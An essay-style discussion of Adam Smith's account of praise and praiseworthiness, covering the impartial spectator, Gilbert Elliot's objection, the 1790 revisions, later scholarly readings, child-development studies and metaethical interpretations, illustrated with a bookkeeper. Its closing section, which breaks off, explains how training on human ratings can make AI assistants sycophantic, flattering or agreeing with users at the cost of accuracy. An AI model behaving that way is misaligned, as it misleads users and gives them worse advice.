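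A more informative test would leave people unsure whether they deserve the praise. Suppose the office has congratulated the bookkeeper on finding the double payment, and a letter arrives that will show whether the firm had in fact owed the supplier both sums. If she cares only about praise, or only about thinking well of herself, she has a reason to throw the letter away unread. But if she wants to deserve the praise, she has a reason to open it. Mandeville might say that she opens it because she is proud of being the sort of person who would, and he would be right about some people. But if her pride makes her risk her good opinion of herself to find out whether it is true, then it has the effect Smith expected of the love of praiseworthiness, and he could accept Mandeville's calling it pride.

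## Does the wish to deserve praise grow out of the wish to be praised?

Even if the bookkeeper opens the letter because she wants to deserve her colleagues' praise, she may want that only because people praised her for honesty when she was small. Mandeville's little girl learned to curtsy that way. Smith faces a difficulty whether this desire is learned or inborn. If it is just the love of praise in another form, we may doubt that it could make anyone stand up to public opinion. If it is inborn, Smith has assumed something he set out to explain. He wanted sympathy to replace Hutcheson's special moral sense, and an inborn wish to deserve approval would be much the same sort of addition.

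A desire can outlast the one it came from. A boy may practise the piano only to please his mother, and still play every evening at fifty, after she has died. In the same way, the love of praiseworthiness could have come from the love of praise and no longer depend on it, so the doubt about its independence is less serious than it looks. But Smith would still have to explain how the change happens, and he gave different accounts at different times.

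### Gilbert Elliot's objection

Gilbert Elliot, a Scottish politician and friend of Hume's, sent Smith an objection in 1759, the year the book came out. His letter is lost, but D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, who edited the standard modern edition, infer from Smith's reply that Elliot asked how conscience could ever differ from popular opinion, or be any better, if it reflects the attitudes of society.

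Smith answered in October. He had started a philosophical letter but decided to change the book instead, and sent Elliot a draft that he said had taken him more time than Elliot could imagine. He wanted to meet the objection while keeping his doctrine that we always judge ourselves by reference to someone else's sentiments. He also asked Elliot to read his chapter on Mandeville and consider whether Smith had made virtue "sufficiently independent of popular opinion".

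In the new passage, which appeared in the second edition of 1761, Smith says we begin life with a natural desire to please our parents, teachers and companions, and for some time pursue the "impossible and absurd project" of winning everyone's approval. We soon find that pleasing one person often means offending another. Even perfectly fair conduct thwarts somebody's interests or wishes, and that person will seldom be fair-minded enough to see our motives as they are. To defend ourselves against these partial judgements, we "set up in our own minds a judge", who is nobody's father, brother or friend but "merely a man in general".

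Suppose a supplier wants a bookkeeper to pay him early, and her manager wants her to hold the money as long as she can. If she asks what someone with no stake would think, she may decide to pay on the date in the contract, which will annoy them both. She is then following her conscience against the wishes of both of them, though she formed that conscience by paying attention to what people think.

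This is a good but incomplete reply to Elliot. When people disagree, conscience has no single opinion to reflect. Smith adds a comparison with eyesight, which shows that we can use imagination to correct a view as well as to copy one. From his desk, the woods and mountains outside look smaller than his room. He isn't fooled, because he can imagine seeing both from nearly equal distances, and he has done this so often that he hardly notices doing it. In the same way, a small loss of our own looks bigger than a stranger's ruin until we imagine how both would look to a third person.

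The reply works less well when everybody agrees. If the bookkeeper grew up in a town where everyone thinks it harmless to cheat foreigners, the "man in general" she imagines may think so too. Craig Smith (2016), in *Peer Review and the Development of the Impartial Spectator*, concludes that the theory remains a form of conventionalism, the view that moral standards come from a society's shared beliefs. He says the imagined spectator knows nothing that real spectators don't, except what we privately think and feel.

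He also describes an unpublished dialogue by the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, in which a speaker asks Smith what a well-informed and impartial observer is, if not "a Virtuous Person". The question is partly about where virtue comes from, because if we already need some virtue to imagine such an observer, imagining him can't be how we first became virtuous.

To answer Elliot about motives, Smith needs to show only that someone who began by wanting to please people could come to care about a judge who disagrees with them, and his story makes that believable. Whether the bookkeeper's conscience is right when it disagrees with the town is a separate question.

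### What Smith changed in 1790

In 1761 Smith said that conscience owes its authority largely to public opinion. The court within us can overturn other people's verdicts, he wrote, but it gets its jurisdiction "in a great measure" from the court it overrules. In the sixth edition he replaced this sentence with the claim that the two courts rest on principles that are related but "in reality different and distinct".

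Smith's preface to the 1790 edition lists the first four chapters of Part III among his main alterations, including a new opening for the discussion of praise. The earlier opening started from our desire for other people's esteem, which "cannot be fully and entirely contented" unless we make ourselves proper objects of it. In that version, we want to deserve esteem because nothing less will fully satisfy our wish to have it. The 1790 opening says that people naturally want to be lovely as well as loved, and that the love of praiseworthiness doesn't come entirely from the love of praise. Two of Smith's five arguments for a separate desire, one based on our admiration of other people and the other on our fitness for society, also first appear in this edition.

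Raphael and Macfie think that Smith had become more sceptical of popular opinion. In 1790 he also added a chapter about how we corrupt our moral sentiments by admiring the rich and neglecting the poor. If people give the rich the respect that wisdom deserves, a conscience that took its authority from popular opinion would be unreliable. This explains why Smith would want conscience to be independent of popular opinion, but it isn't evidence that conscience is independent.

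Scholars disagree about how far Smith changed his mind. In *The Impartial Spectator*, Raphael (2009) finds "a substantial difference" between the first five editions and the sixth. According to Sivertsen, Raphael argued elsewhere that the first, second and sixth editions differ in emphasis, not in the elements of the theory. These judgements needn't conflict, because Raphael's remark about emphasis mainly concerned the impartial spectator, and it is Sivertsen who extends it to the love of praiseworthiness.

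The two statements about the courts can be reconciled. In 1761 Smith was asking how the court of conscience arose, or "the origin of its institution". In 1790 he described what each court's authority rests on once we have both. Similarly, American courts took much of their law from England, but no American judge now needs an English judge's permission to decide a case. Smith also kept much of the older story in 1790, including the solitary man who can't judge himself because he has no mirror. He even says that conscience reveals the human part of its origin when it gives way to the crowd, which suggests he still thought it owed something to other people.

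Still, the change affects the meaning as well as the tone. Readers of the earlier opening would naturally suppose that people wish to deserve esteem in order to have it, and in 1790 Smith took care to prevent that reading.

### Being and seeming

Ryan Hanley, in a 2009 book on Smith and virtue, treats the love of praiseworthiness as much more independent of the love of praise. He reads Smith as answering Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men* (1754). Rousseau thought that life in society encourages *amour-propre*, a kind of self-love that depends on comparing ourselves with others and winning their regard, and that leads people to care more about how they appear than about what they are. Smith knew the argument well, since he had translated parts of the *Discourse* for the *Edinburgh Review* in 1756.

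According to Sivertsen, Hanley thinks Smith saw the same danger in commercial society, where people can get ahead by being well thought of even if they haven't earned it. In Hanley's reading, Smith's solution was a love of praiseworthiness "both logically and temporally prior" to the love of praise. If we wanted to be good before we wanted to seem good, then society didn't create that wish, though it may corrupt it.

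Sivertsen thinks it is almost certainly wrong to put the wish to deserve praise first, and Smith's account of growing up supports him. A child can't want to deserve praise until she notices that people sometimes praise the wrong things. She notices this by looking at herself from outside, which she does because she wants approval. Hanley could reply that in 1790 Smith says the love of praise seems to come in great measure from the love of praiseworthiness. But Smith says so only about "this case", in which someone has already judged herself admirable and is glad to find that others agree.

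At a 2015 workshop in Oslo, Hanley told Sivertsen that he would now call the love of praiseworthiness "lexically" prior. Sivertsen takes this to mean that it should override the love of praise whenever the two conflict. Smith surely agrees, but this priority doesn't explain how people come to want to deserve praise.

On a weaker version of Hanley's view, the love of praiseworthiness is a basic part of human nature that doesn't derive from anything else, no matter when it first appears. Smith does say that nature endowed us with it. However, Sivertsen points out that Smith uses the word "original" only for the desire to please. Nature also gives us things that develop only after birth, such as wisdom teeth.

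In a 2006 essay, Lauren Brubaker explains how such a natural desire could oppose its own source. As Sivertsen presents the essay, Smith sometimes uses "nature" to mean whatever keeps the species alive, and sometimes whatever makes human beings happy and good. At III.5.9, for instance, Smith compares an industrious knave who works his land with a good man too idle to work his. Nature gives the knave the harvest. We think this unjust and try to correct it, and Smith says nature directs us to do that too. Brubaker thinks the love of praiseworthiness also develops out of our natural sentiments, with the help of judgement and reflection, and can then sustain us when we lose the approval we originally wanted.

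This would be a better answer to Rousseau than Hanley's, because Smith could admit that we begin by caring about how we seem and still hold that we can come to care about deserving praise.

### Redirecting the love of praise

Brubaker says that the desire to deserve praise develops, and Sivertsen tries to explain how. He thinks we begin with a love of praise from other people and gradually redirect it towards an impartial spectator we imagine. We do this by learning to predict what other people will say about us, then to work out what they would say if they were well informed, and finally if they were also impartial.

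The bookkeeper might have learned this way when she was a trainee. In her first month she finds out that the manager likes neat columns, so before handing in each page, she checks it as he would. The spectator she imagines is only her prediction of how the manager will react.

Then the manager praises her for a page that a colleague wrote. She knows he wouldn't have praised her if he had known who wrote it. She starts asking herself what he would say if he knew all the facts, so the spectator she imagines is now better informed than the real one.

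Later the manager's nephew joins the firm. The manager knows that the nephew and the trainee have done equally good work, but he praises only the nephew, and more information wouldn't change that. So the trainee asks herself what he would say if he weren't the nephew's uncle, and the spectator she now imagines can disagree with everyone in the office.

Sivertsen observes that when we judge ourselves, being impartial is harder than being informed. The trainee knows better than anyone what she did and why, but she is at least as partial to herself as the manager is to his nephew. In the first edition, Smith complained that nothing in the world is "such a smoother of wrinkles as is every man's imagination" when he looks at his own character.

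These steps explain how the trainee learns to judge what deserves praise, but not why she would want to deserve it. A good salesman also knows how he looks to his customers, but he may use that knowledge only to sell them things. Sivertsen explains the wish to deserve praise by a desire for mutual sympathy, which he also finds behind the love of praise. When the trainee judges her own conduct impartially, she wants to be able to sympathize with it, just as she wants other people to.

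But if she wants only to agree with herself, it is unclear why she needs an impartial spectator. She could imagine someone who adores everything she does, much as the liar at the dinner party admires himself through his listeners' eyes. Sivertsen gives part of an answer in saying that when we see ourselves as strangers do, we learn that we matter no more to them than they do to us. Once she has learned that, she may find a doting spectator hard to believe in, though many people still manage it. If she refuses to, she seems to care already about whether the approval is deserved, which is the concern we were trying to explain. Ferguson's complaint applies here as well.

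Smith's 1790 paragraph on admiration can supply what is missing. The trainee who admired the older clerk wanted to be as careful as he was. An imaginary flatterer can't help her with that, because he would praise her whether she was careful or not. AdamSmithWorks makes the related suggestion that we form our idea of the highest spectator partly from people we look up to, living or dead, real or imaginary.

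The love of praiseworthiness may therefore have two sources. We learn to see ourselves from outside by trying to please people, and we learn what we would like to see in ourselves by admiring some of them. In 1790 Smith wrote that the love of praiseworthiness does not come "altogether" from the love of praise, which allows that some of it does.

If we do redirect our love of praise toward being praiseworthy, we can redirect too much of it. Sivertsen, pointing to Smith's own discussion of fanatics, warns that people who stop caring about actual praise and blame may become morally arrogant, which can do more harm than vanity. A vain manager would still mind if his staff called him a bully, but a morally arrogant one might not.

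### What children want

Sivertsen also compares his account with experiments on infants and children, some of which seem to favour an inborn moral sense. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed six-month-old infants one character helping another to reach a goal and one getting in the way, and found that the infants preferred the helper. The same researchers later reported similar results at three months. Other psychologists, including Scarf and colleagues (2012), have questioned these findings. Scarf and colleagues argued that the infants might be responding to simple associations rather than judging anyone's conduct. Hamlin and her colleagues replied, but researchers dispute the results, so we should be careful about resting much on them.

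Little in Smith's account depends on who is right. An infant who prefers a helpful character likes what somebody else did, but she may not want to be helpful herself, let alone to deserve approval for it. Smith thinks we judge other people before we judge ourselves, so he could accept the findings or do without them.

Warneken and Tomasello (2009) offer more relevant evidence. Toddlers of 14 to 18 months help other people whether or not an adult rewards them. This seems to be good conduct without any love of praise, but a toddler who hands back something a stranger dropped may just want the stranger to have it. Smith distinguishes this concern for other people from wanting to deserve their approval.

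Infants are not impartial, either. In an experiment by Hamlin and colleagues (2013), infants of nine and fourteen months chose between green beans and graham crackers, and then saw a puppet choose. They wanted others to help the puppet if it shared their taste and to harm it if it didn't. Sivertsen finds this hard to reconcile with Hanley's view that the love of praiseworthiness is inborn and strong enough to withstand the corruptions of society.

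The studies of older children are more useful, because the children had to decide how to act. Blake and McAuliffe (2011) found that children of four to seven objected to getting fewer sweets than another child but not to getting more, while eight-year-olds objected to both. Sheskin, Bloom and Wynn (2014) found that five- and six-year-olds would even accept less if it meant the other child got less still.

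These younger children already know what is fair. In a study by Kogut (2012), children of five and six knew the norm but preferred to act selfishly. At seven and eight they shared fairly but took no pleasure in it, and at nine and ten they shared fairly and enjoyed it. Paul Harris and his colleagues (2013) found that children between three and eight agreed that a rule of fair sharing applied to them as much as to anyone. Those under seven correctly predicted that they would keep more than their share, so they weren't overcome by temptation at the last moment. The seven- and eight-year-olds expected to share fairly and did.

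So children seem to recognise a standard some years before they much want to meet it. Sivertsen's three steps left open this gap between judging what deserves praise and wanting to deserve it. He concludes that we take about eight years to develop a robust desire to act on an impartial view of ourselves. If fair sharing is a good sign of that desire, Hanley was wrong to write in 2009 that the love of praiseworthiness comes first in time. The weaker view that it is a basic part of our nature could still be true, since such a desire might mature late.

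The studies don't show that the wish to deserve praise comes from the wish to be praised. Children might instead learn to care about fairness because they admire an older sister, or because nobody will play with a cheat. We also can't tell from the ages alone whether an eight-year-old who shares her sweets wants to be fair or wants the experimenter to think she is.

Sivertsen proposes a test, predicting that people who are better at sympathising with themselves will be more independent in their moral judgements. But Smith's proud man, who agrees with himself about everything and ignores everyone else, might score high on both measures. It would be more informative to follow the same children for several years and record how much an audience affects them and whether they share when nobody can find out. If Sivertsen is right, they should care about the audience first, and become fairer in private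 as they get better at seeing themselves from outside. If many of them shared fairly in private before they cared who was watching, the love of praise would be an unlikely source of the love of praiseworthiness.

Sivertsen's account also implies that children need to encounter some misplaced praise. The trainee learned to look beyond the manager's opinion because he praised her by mistake and then favoured his nephew. Smith says at III.3.22 that parents indulge a very young child, who first meets people without this partiality at school. A child whom everyone praised for everything would have little reason to set up a judge of her own.

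## If morality rests on feeling, what makes anything praiseworthy?

Someone who judges her own conduct still has to worry about whether her judgment is right. When the bookkeeper kept quiet about a customer's double payment, her colleagues knew exactly what she had done, approved, and bought her a drink. Smith can't appeal to reason to show that they were wrong. He allows in Part VII that we use reason to form general moral rules, but only by induction from particular cases, and he thinks our "first perceptions of right and wrong" in those cases come from feeling. So he still has to explain why anyone else's feeling should count for more than theirs.

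On the simplest theory of this kind, being praiseworthy just means being praised. The bookkeeper then deserves her drink, and Smith's distinction disappears. Smith thinks people are praiseworthy when a well-informed and impartial spectator would approve of them. Both definitions mention only feelings, but they give different results for Jean Calas. If blameworthy means blamed, Calas was blameworthy when people in Toulouse condemned him, and became blameless only as Voltaire won people round, though by then he was dead and what happened the night his son died had not changed. On Smith's definition he was blameless throughout. The people who condemned him had the facts wrong and, as Catholics judging a Protestant, were probably not impartial either. A whole city can be wrong in this way, because the standard is how people would feel if they were well informed and impartial, and perhaps nobody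 in the city is.

### Whose approval counts?

Smith still has to explain why he chose this spectator and not someone else. In *Sentiments and Spectators*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord reconstructs the reasoning from a practical problem. We can't please everyone, and some of those we do please will have misunderstood what we did, so we have to ask whose approval to seek. We discount people who are wrong about our conduct or circumstances, and people whose own stake in the matter would sway them. That leaves the approval of someone informed and impartial. We can then apply this standard to our own judgments, and ask whether the people we admire merit our admiration and whether we have been judging them by a good standard.

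In a later paper, *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment* (2014), Sayre-McCord compares praiseworthiness to colour. On a familiar view, to be blue just is to look a certain way to people with normal eyesight in normal light. We didn't first find out by some other method which things were blue, and then discover that daylight showed them correctly. Likewise, Sayre-McCord denies that Smith picked these conditions because they help us detect a praiseworthiness that was there anyway. But as he points out, this means that we need some other argument for preferring these conditions.

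One argument is that approval given from ignorance or self-interest isn't a response to our conduct. Mistaken praise is really for another person, and self-interested praise has a similar fault. Suppose one of the colleagues who bought the drink had overpaid a shop, and the cashier had noticed and kept quiet. He would be furious, even though the cashier did just what the bookkeeper did. So he seems to admire the bookkeeper mostly for his share of the money. If she wants people to approve of what she did, she has good reason to ignore approval that would vanish if they had lost the money.

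As Sayre-McCord explains Smith's account, we judge the merit of an action by imagining ourselves in the place of the people it affects and noticing whether we feel grateful or resentful. The bookkeeper's colleagues imagine only the firm's side, which takes no effort because they are on it. The spectator also imagines being the customer. Smith adds that we share a victim's resentment only if we disapprove of the motive behind the injury, so the spectator would not side with a customer who was angry at being charged the agreed price. But the bookkeeper wanted the firm to keep money that wasn't its own. The spectator can't sympathise with that motive, so he shares the customer's resentment and disapproves of what she did. Her colleagues' admiration is therefore undeserved, even though they know all the facts.

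### How much does the spectator know?

Philosophers often read Smith as an early ideal observer theorist. The best-known version of that theory is Roderick Firth's. Firth, an American philosopher, in 1952 explained moral claims in terms of how an imaginary observer would react. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

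Sayre-McCord notes that Smith's spectator needs only to understand accurately the particular people involved, their situation and their intentions, and to have no personal stake. Smith never requires him to know the long-term effects of an action or to care equally about everyone it might affect. The spectator still has feelings, because without them he could not approve of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as free only of partial feelings.

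The spectator also has some human quirks, which Smith calls irregularities of sentiment. The spectator sympathises more easily with disappointed lovers than with people who have lost a leg, because disappointment is easier to imagine than bodily pain. Fashion, custom and rank influence him to some extent, and so does luck. He feels more grateful to someone who has helped than to someone who tried just as hard and failed, and he blames a murderer more than a man who shot and missed.

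Luck affects who is praiseworthy. Suppose two bookkeepers check their ledgers equally carefully. One finds a double payment of £30,000, and the other finds nothing because her firm has made no mistakes. Smith's spectator will admire the first more, so on Smith's definition she is more praiseworthy, though the only difference between them is luck. If we removed luck's effect on the spectator's feelings, as Firth's followers might wish, the spectator would admire them equally.

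Smith says we all accept in the abstract that luck should make no difference to merit, and he once calls its influence a great disorder in our sentiments. But he also defends that influence as useful. If we praised good intentions as much as good results, people would have less reason to get anything done. And if we punished bad intentions as severely as bad acts, we would be tempted to pry into everyone's thoughts.

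Sayre-McCord argues that usefulness is not the real standard here, even though the spectator seems merely to serve it, because Smith denies that happiness is valuable however people come by it. The colleagues' pleasure in the customer's money doesn't count in favour of keeping it. The spectator has to approve of a kind of happiness before its usefulness can count for anything, so Smith still relies on the spectator when defending the spectator.

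That clears Smith of inconsistency, but it doesn't settle the case of the two bookkeepers. A firm might sensibly pay a bonus for every error found, because it can count errors more easily than it can measure care, but that doesn't mean the luckier bookkeeper deserves more praise. Sayre-McCord considers whether Smith is only defending a useful mistake. He thinks Smith took such judgements to be correct, but admits the text is ambiguous.

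The spectator's limits have one large advantage, which is that we can take up his position. AdamSmithWorks' *The Psychological and Normative Framework of TMS* (2020) calls Smith's account a "modest" ideal observer theory for this reason. The conditions are hypothetical, but we can construct them from our experience of judging people and being judged. The bookkeeper can find out what happened to the customer's payment and ask how she would feel about it if she didn't work there, but she has no idea how she would feel if she knew everything.

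### The man who cheers an execution

The people of Toulouse lacked the facts, and the colleagues had a stake in the money. Smith describes a harder case in an argument against Hutcheson (VII.iii.3.9), where someone knows the facts and has no stake in the matter but still approves of something dreadful.

Hutcheson argued that the moral sense can't itself be virtuous or vicious, just as sight can't itself be black or white. On his view, if a man approved of cruelty as the highest virtue, his moral sense would be strange and inconvenient, but we could not call it evil. Smith replies by imagining a man who shouts with admiration at "a barbarous and unmerited execution" ordered by a tyrant. We would certainly call this man evil, and Smith thinks we would detest him even more than the tyrant, who may at least have the excuse of acting from jealousy or fear.

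Smith concludes that we approve and disapprove of other people's approval, as well as of their actions. He thinks sympathy explains this easily. We approve of our neighbour's approval of a third person when it matches our own, and disapprove when it doesn't. Smith asks why we need a moral sense to explain approval in any other case if a match of feelings is enough to explain it in this one.

Hutcheson could answer that we are condemning the man's cruelty in enjoying someone's death, not his moral sense. But if the man felt no thrill and remarked quietly on the way home that the killing was noble, we would still think something was badly wrong with his moral judgement, so Smith seems to be right.

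But the example also causes trouble for Smith. The man approves, and he seems to be an informed and impartial spectator, since he can see what is happening and gains nothing by it. Smith can't dismiss his admiration just because it conflicts with our horror, since the conflict counts equally against our horror. Smith needs a spectator with ordinary human sympathies, and Sayre-McCord includes concern for other people's welfare among the qualities that make a spectator's approval count. We can defend this requirement as part of Smith's theory rather than an ad hoc addition. On his account, to judge an action's merit we have to imagine being the people it affects. Either the man in the crowd hasn't imagined being the prisoner, or he has and felt no resentment, in which case he can't judge merit in Smith's way.

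### Is "proper object" circular?

We might still suspect that we are excluding the man in the crowd because we dislike his verdict. If we keep adjusting the spectator until he gives the right answers, we must already know them, and he doesn't explain them. The wording at III.2.1 adds to the suspicion. Smith calls a praiseworthy person the "proper object" of praise, which sounds like someone who ought to be praised, and that is what we wanted Smith to explain.

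Cohon (2019) writes in *Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith* that sentimentalists think actions are good because we value them, not the other way round. They therefore have to explain what valuing is without relying on an independent standard of goodness.

Smith can avoid circularity if he describes the spectator in purely psychological terms. People can know who did what, have no stake in the matter and notice that they share a feeling, whether or not they ought to have it. Firth similarly gave his observer complete knowledge of non-moral facts only, because an observer who knew the moral facts would already have the answer. Ordinary sympathy is also a psychological condition, like normal eyesight, which an optician can test without first deciding what colour the sky is. Smith can then use "proper object" to mean whatever such a spectator would approve of, without needing the phrase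 to describe the spectator.

In his 2014 paper, Sayre-McCord also reaches the spectator by a route that is harder to protect from this objection. He reads Smith as starting from the desire to be praiseworthy and asking what would satisfy it. Ignorant or biased praise doesn't satisfy it, but knowing that an informed and impartial spectator would approve does, whether or not anyone actually approves. A hungry baby finds out that milk satisfies it without knowing what milk is, and we might find out what we want in the same way, even though it may seem that we would have to know what praiseworthiness is before we could tell that we had it.

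The difficulty is that different things satisfy different people. Brennan's speaker may enjoy sincere praise for a paper he knows to be flawed, and the liar at the dinner party is delighted with applause for a rescue he invented. Smith would say that neither has a well-formed mind. But if a well-formed mind is one that cares about deserving praise, then consulting only well-formed minds makes the argument circular. It is safer to define the spectator first and treat what satisfies people as evidence of what they want.

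A purely psychological standard has a consequence many readers will dislike. If a drug in the water made everyone enjoy cruelty, cruelty would become part of ordinary human feeling, and cheering at executions might become praiseworthy. Smith could reply that by "ordinary sympathies" he means the ones we have now, so the drugged population would be wrong. But they could define the phrase by their own sympathies and say that we are wrong. This raises the question of why anyone should care what this spectator feels, which is a different problem from circularity.

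### Why should we heed the spectator?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Smith as answering this question with what the philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls a "reflective endorsement" argument. We ask whether we can approve of our faculty of moral approval after considering how it works, rather than whether moral claims are true. The faculty has to be acceptable by its own standards and by those of our other ways of approving of things, especially self-interest. It could fail by either standard. Hume argued that the understanding undermines itself when we apply its methods to themselves, though he thought that our moral sense does better.

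Smith also appeals to self-interest. He says most of our happiness comes from knowing that people love us, and they normally love us only if we behave as the spectator would wish. If we don't, we also suffer from a bad conscience and the fear of discovery. This is a good reason to care about morality in general, but a weaker reason to care about deserving praise. The bookkeeper whose manager praised her by mistake would be just as popular if she kept quiet, and so would the one who kept the customer's money. In these cases Smith has to rely on conscience, and someone with a weak conscience would lose little by keeping quiet.

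Sayre-McCord raises a further problem about the spectator's approval of himself. For Hume, when we think about our own pattern of approval, we might come to disapprove of it. But for Smith, approval is only a match of feelings, and the spectator always shares his own feelings, so he will always approve of himself. We could ask a different spectator to judge him, but then, as Sayre-McCord says, it would be unclear why we don't use that other spectator for everything.

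His solution is to ask instead whether the spectator would approve of our relying on him when we make moral judgements. Suppose that people who often consulted this imaginary stranger became cold towards their friends, and at hospital bedsides checked whether their own distress was of the correct degree. The spectator would sympathise with the friends, and might disapprove of our consulting him so much.

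We often examine our own standards in this way. A manager who thinks of himself as fair may judge how hard his staff work by how late they stay. He then notices that the people who leave at five have children to collect, and that several of them start at seven. He now thinks his standard was unfair, so he has reason to think he praised the wrong people. If we find that a moral standard is morally bad, we have reason to think its verdicts are mistaken. Sayre-McCord takes this to be distinctive of moral judgements, and finds it in Smith's reply to Hutcheson. By contrast, finding a moral fault in our eyesight wouldn't show that the sky isn't blue.

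However, a bad standard may count as good when judged by itself. Gentlemen who fought duels admired men who would die over an insult, and probably also thought it admirable to judge people by that code. Sayre-McCord says this sort of self-approval "is no evidence of truth". Failing this test is a serious defect in a standard, but passing shows only that the standard lacks that defect. AdamSmithWorks doubts that Smith needs the test, since he makes little use of it and already requires the spectator to be informed and impartial.

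Smith therefore has nothing very persuasive to say to someone who doesn't care about deserving praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that nobody else does either, because a defence of morality that appeals to nothing moral may be impossible. The bookkeeper is easier to help because she already wants to deserve her colleagues' praise. She only needs to know whether the impartial spectator is the right judge of whether she does, and he is a better judge than her colleagues if their approval depends on their bonuses.

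### When everyone shares the prejudice

The bookkeeper may still imagine the spectator badly, because she learned how to feel from the people around her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Fleischacker says he thinks this is a weakness in Smith's theory. The spectator judges by feeling, and societies shape what their members feel. We also develop the spectator while trying to get on with our neighbours, and Smith never suggests that the spectator's norms differ from theirs. If a society despises people who are poor, black or gay, Fleischacker expects many of its members to imagine a spectator who despises them too. He concedes that Smith couldn't easily solve this without giving up some central parts of his theory.

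Smith knew that custom could corrupt moral feelings. His worst example, in Part V, is the killing of newborn infants in ancient Greece, which even Plato and Aristotle accepted. Better information would probably not have changed their minds, and neither seems to have had anything to gain from the practice.

The economist Amartya Sen thinks Smith offers a remedy. Smith says we try to examine our conduct as "any other fair and impartial spectator" would, and Sen takes this to include disinterested people from other societies. Suppose the bookkeeper lives in the town where everybody thinks it harmless to cheat foreigners. She can't rely on her neighbours, and the foreigners have a stake in the answer, so she should ask people from a third country. They probably don't share her town's blind spot, so their opinion would be better evidence than her neighbours'. Smith himself judged Athens from a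 distance, and he condemned the infanticide that Plato had accepted.

But distant people may share our prejudices or have different ones. For much of history, someone who asked about slavery in other countries would have found people who accepted it there too. Sen's advice also gives the bookkeeper no way to decide between two distant societies that disagree, though she would at least learn that her town's view wasn't the only possible one.

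In *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, Ben-Moshe describes how a society might correct itself from the inside. Suppose one group doesn't regard another as its equals. Members of the first group learn more about the others' lives and imagine being in their situation. They begin to take the others' interests into account, which makes it easier to imagine being one of them, and in time they see those interests as equal to their own. Resentment can help, because we sometimes resent an injustice on behalf of people who have learned not to resent it themselves. Ben-Moshe thinks the wish to be worthy of approval may also motivate people to make these changes, if part of that wish is a desire for greater impartiality.

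This may happen, but people can stop at any stage, and a comfortable group may never start. Learning more doesn't always help, since a slave-owner could know his slaves' lives in detail. Philosophers who rely on reason have no sure remedy either. Fleischacker points out that Kant still held racist and sexist views long after arguing that all human beings have equal worth.

Ben-Moshe is more convincing when he separates the standard from our attempts to apply it. The spectator whom a prejudiced man imagines is only his guess about how an informed and impartial person would feel, and the guess may be wrong. So his society's prejudice doesn't make the people he despises contemptible. But this works only if a truly impartial spectator would not share the prejudice, and a person can have no stake in a matter and still be prejudiced about it. Ben-Moshe therefore also requires that an impartial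 spectator not arbitrarily leave out anyone's interests. That gives the right answer about slavery and infanticide, but we have to know which exclusions are arbitrary, and that looks like a moral question. Smith can protect his standard from local prejudice by defining the spectator as someone who treats people as equals, but then he can no longer explain equality by what the spectator feels.

### Three ways to understand "she deserves it"

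So far we have taken Smith to mean that a person is praiseworthy if a certain kind of spectator would approve of her. This is a response-based reading, because it makes praiseworthiness depend on how people would respond under specified conditions. Some of Smith's remarks suggest other readings.

On a subjectivist reading, a speaker who calls the bookkeeper praiseworthy reports that she or her society approves of the bookkeeper. Smith writes that he judges another man's resentment by his own and has no other way to do so. At III.2.7 he even equates the desire to be what ought to be approved of with a desire to be "what he himself approves of in other men".

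An expressivist thinks that moral claims express attitudes instead of describing anything. Someone who shouts "Bravo!" at a concert shows that she is pleased without reporting it. On this view, saying that someone deserves praise works in much the same way.

| | Subjectivism | Response-based reading | Expressivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a speaker does by saying "she deserves praise" | Reports that the speaker, or the speaker's society, approves | Describes how an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator would feel | Voices approval of praising her |
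| Can everyone be wrong about her? | Not if they know their own feelings | Yes | Yes, but to say so is to voice another attitude |
| Main cost | Praise and praiseworthiness come apart only by mistake about one's own feelings | Desert depends on human feelings, including their quirks | Desert is not a further fact to discover |

Subjectivism can't preserve Smith's distinction. If the colleagues do approve of the bookkeeper, then what they say about her is true, and there is nothing more for her to deserve. The man at the execution would also be right. Subjectivists also struggle to explain disagreement. If the colleagues say she deserves a drink and the customer says she doesn't, each side is only describing its own feelings, and both may be accurate. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory avoids this problem because everyone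 is making claims about the same observer. Smith can say the same as long as there is one answer to how his spectator would feel.

The remarks that sound subjectivist are mostly about how we come to approve of things. We have to judge with our own feelings, just as we have to see with our own eyes, but either may be wrong. Smith's phrase at III.2.7 is harder to reconcile with this reading. Perhaps he assumed that what a man approves of in others, when he has nothing to gain, is usually what an impartial spectator would approve of.

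An expressivist can keep more of the distinction than we might expect. When the customer says, "They all admire her, but she doesn't deserve it," he describes the colleagues' admiration and expresses his own disapproval of it. This is close to what Smith thinks we do when we hear the man cheering at the execution. The customer can even allow that he might be mistaken, by expressing a readiness to change his mind if he learned more or calmed down.

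Sayre-McCord treats this kind of reading as at best a fallback, in case Smith turns out to have no workable standard. He thinks Smith wanted to explain the difference between getting approval and meriting it, and would have been frustrated if he couldn't. That seems right about Smith's intentions, since when Smith says that the man within can correct a false judgement, he seems to mean that there is something to be right about. But an expressivist could accept most of what Smith says about how people feel and what they want, without having to say exactly what the spectator is like.

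On any of these readings, the bookkeeper can find out whether the customer really paid twice and how her colleagues feel about it. On the response-based reading, she can also ask how someone informed, impartial and sympathetic would feel about what she did, and that question has an answer. If the expressivist is right, she can only ask herself what to feel. She might still give the money back, but once she has decided what to feel, there is nothing further for her to have got right.

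## How does training on approval produce assistants that flatter?

Companies that build AI assistants also have to decide whose approval counts, because they train the assistants partly on what people approve of. An assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Further training, based partly on people's ratings of its answers, makes some kinds of answer more likely. If the raters like to be agreed with, this training can produce what AI researchers call sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, praise or affirm users even when this makes the answers less accurate or the advice worse.

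### From ratings to habits

Suppose the bookkeeper asks an assistant whether her letter to the supplier is rude. The assistant might answer that the letter is firm and professional, or that the second paragraph effectively calls the supplier a thief.

Training on ratings has three steps. First, people, or another model in their place, compare answers and say which is better. The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict these ratings, because people couldn't rate all the answers that training requires. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

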